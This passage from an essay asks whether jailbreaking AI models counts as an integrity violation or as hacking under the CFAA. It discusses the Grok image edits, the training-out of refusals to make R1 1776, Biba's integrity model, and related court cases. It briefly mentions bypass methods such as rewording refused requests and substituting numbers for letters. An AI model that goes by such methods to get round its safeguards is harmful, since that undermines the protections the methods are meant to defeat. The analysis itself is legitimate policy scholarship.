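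It is not entirely clear what xAI intended. Its acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but Grok still allowed many sexualized edits. Some users may therefore have broken the policy just by asking, without circumventing anything. In the middle of the month, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. From then on, a user who got such a picture by rewording a refused request would be jailbreaking Grok, although the harm to the woman in the picture would be the same as before.

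A company in this position might even prefer to call the pictures jailbreaks, because the word implies that the users are to blame. If a plain request was enough to produce them, the company is much more responsible.

### Weights that someone else may change

DeepSeek released R1's weights under a license that lets anyone modify them, so Perplexity was entitled to train out the refusals to make R1 1776. NIST's definition of system integrity refers to unauthorized manipulation, and DeepSeek had authorized this change. Whoever runs a copy of a model would presumably have more authority over it than the company that made the original. It seems wrong to say that Perplexity attacked its own copy, although such a change would count as a jailbreak under MITRE's ATLAS catalog.

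Some licenses are more restrictive. Meta, for instance, released Llama 2 with a policy that prohibits certain high-risk uses. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that developers can enforce such terms. Such a license depends on copyright in the model's weights, which may be too functional to qualify. The terms might still bind people as a contract, but only those who agreed to them. Researchers regularly re-upload models under different licenses, and someone who downloads one of these copies may not have agreed to the original terms. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms.

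Whether a change to a downloaded model is "unauthorized" could therefore depend on an unsettled point of copyright law. This is an odd test of a model's integrity, since the altered model behaves the same way however a court rules.

The developer's intention works worst as a standard when other people can download and retrain the model. A hospital might retrain such a model to discuss drug overdoses frankly with its doctors, and would then consider a refusal a fault. But if the hospital's intention can replace the developer's, so can a criminal's. Removing every refusal from a downloaded model would then not be an integrity attack, even though the criminal who does it may be more dangerous than someone who gets one prohibited answer from a hosted chatbot.

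### A property that implies no approval

Defenders of the integrity view can accept all three cases. Biba compared a system with integrity to a person with integrity, who behaves consistently by some standard, and added that "no statement (or decision) about the quality of the standard is implied". On this account, integrity is descriptive. If a prisoner picks the lock of a cell, the lock has failed, whether the prisoner is a murderer or a journalist. Saying so doesn't imply that the journalist belonged in prison. Likewise, we can say a user violated R1's integrity and be glad they did.

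No reading of the three cases refutes this reply, but its drawback is that words like "attack" and "violation" normally suggest that someone did wrong. This causes no trouble in most of computer security, because nearly everyone agrees that a bank's customers shouldn't be able to alter its records. Biba's report assumes that someone outside the system has already determined that the system performs properly, but people often disagree about whether a chatbot does.

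Anyone who argues that developers should prevent a jailbreak because it violates integrity also needs the premise that the developer was right to withhold the output. That premise is easy to defend when the output is ransomware, but not when it is an accurate history of 1989.

Companies can gain from leaving this premise out. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*). The prompts may have produced output that OpenAI meant to withhold, which would be a violation in the descriptive sense. But that wouldn't establish whether OpenAI had infringed the newspaper's copyright, or whether the newspaper was wrong to look for evidence that it had.

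The label is still somewhat useful as a warning about reliability. If replacing letters with numbers gets past R1's political censorship, the same trick may get past its refusals to write malware, which matters even to people who despise the censorship. A bank choosing a model also wants to know whether customers can get it to ignore its instructions, whatever those instructions are. Qi and colleagues argue that a broken guardrail matters even when the output is useless, and this part of their argument doesn't depend on the developer having good intentions.

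### Breaking terms and breaking into a computer

American courts have disagreed about whether a computer owner's wishes are enough to make someone a hacker. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorized access. If an owner's written terms determine what is authorized, anyone who breaks a website's terms of service may have committed a crime. Some courts accepted roughly this view, as *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) noted at the time, while others required the person to have bypassed a technical barrier.

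The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had legitimate access to a police database and used it to get information to sell, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. The Court ruled for him six to three, according to *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*. The Court asked whether the "gates" to the information were up or down, meaning whether he was entitled to access it. They were up, so his improper purpose did not make his access a violation.

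*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) takes the decision to mean that people with access aren't liable under the CFAA for using that access in ways the owner dislikes. It adds that the Court did not say that only technical restrictions count. The Justice Department has since gone further. Its policy, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer, bars prosecutors from bringing a case "solely" because someone broke the terms of a web service open to the public.

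The thief who pastes in stolen code and simply asks for its vulnerabilities is in much the same position as Van Buren, because they have an account and use it for a purpose the usage policy forbids. A jailbreaker also has an account but bypasses a guardrail, so the legal question is whether the guardrail counts as a second gate in addition to the account.

Albert and colleagues find support for both answers in the Court's opinion. Some passages suggest that a person must enter a part of the computer that is closed to them. A jailbreaker only types into the text box, like a thief who stays outside a closed door and tricks someone inside into revealing a secret. Other passages suggest that obtaining information from an "off limits" area is enough, and a safety filter might make an area off limits. Albert and colleagues conclude that a user who already has access could plausibly be liable, but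 that the law is unclear.

Their main example is a user who extracts private training data, which existed before the user asked for it. Ransomware that a model writes on request wasn't already stored in an off-limits folder, so it is harder to say which area of the computer it came from.

The CFAA also covers damage, which it defines as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Courts have read this definition narrowly, even though it sounds as if Congress had adopted the integrity view. One court held that integrity requires "some diminution in the completeness or usability of data". A typical jailbreak would probably not count as damage, because a chatbot that writes ransomware for one user still works as well as before for the next. Someone who planted a trigger in the model's training data would have a weaker defense.

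Courts have had few chances to settle this. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI, sued three competitors in 2025. It accused one of them, Veracity Health, of breaking its terms of service to get information out of its product. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) called this a "prompt-hack" case. OpenEvidence settled with Veracity, dropped another suit, and settled the last in October 2026, according to Hughes (2026) in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a jailbreak prompt can violate the CFAA.

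A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity came closer to the question of whose permission counts. Amazon objected to Perplexity's Comet agent, which shops on Amazon's website for users who ask it to. In March 2026 a district judge sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage, finding that Comet's access was unauthorized even if users had consented, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An appeals court lifted the resulting injunction on August 4 because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). That reason concerns who accessed the computers, which nobody disputes when a user types a jailbreak into a chatbot.

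Shared social norms, rather than the owner's intention, could set the standard. Kerr (2016), in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, argues that authorization depends on shared understandings of what counts as an invasion. Most people understand that a password page is there to keep strangers out. It is less clear that they see a chatbot's refusal that way, since people often reword questions when a chatbot misunderstands them, and some refusals are misunderstandings.

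Even a clear case of hacking leaves open whether the person deserves punishment. Albert and colleagues point out that good motives are no defense for entering a computer without authorization, because courts ask only whether the person meant to get in. The Justice Department considers motive separately, and its policy since 2022 has been not to prosecute good-faith security research. Officials thus decide whether someone broke in separately from whether to blame them, which is close to the descriptive reply.

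Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislators, rather than companies' terms, distinguish good uses of AI from bad ones. A law could then prohibit the edited photographs even while xAI allowed them. But Chinese law required DeepSeek's model to uphold official values, so a legislature's intention can be as hard to defend as a developer's.
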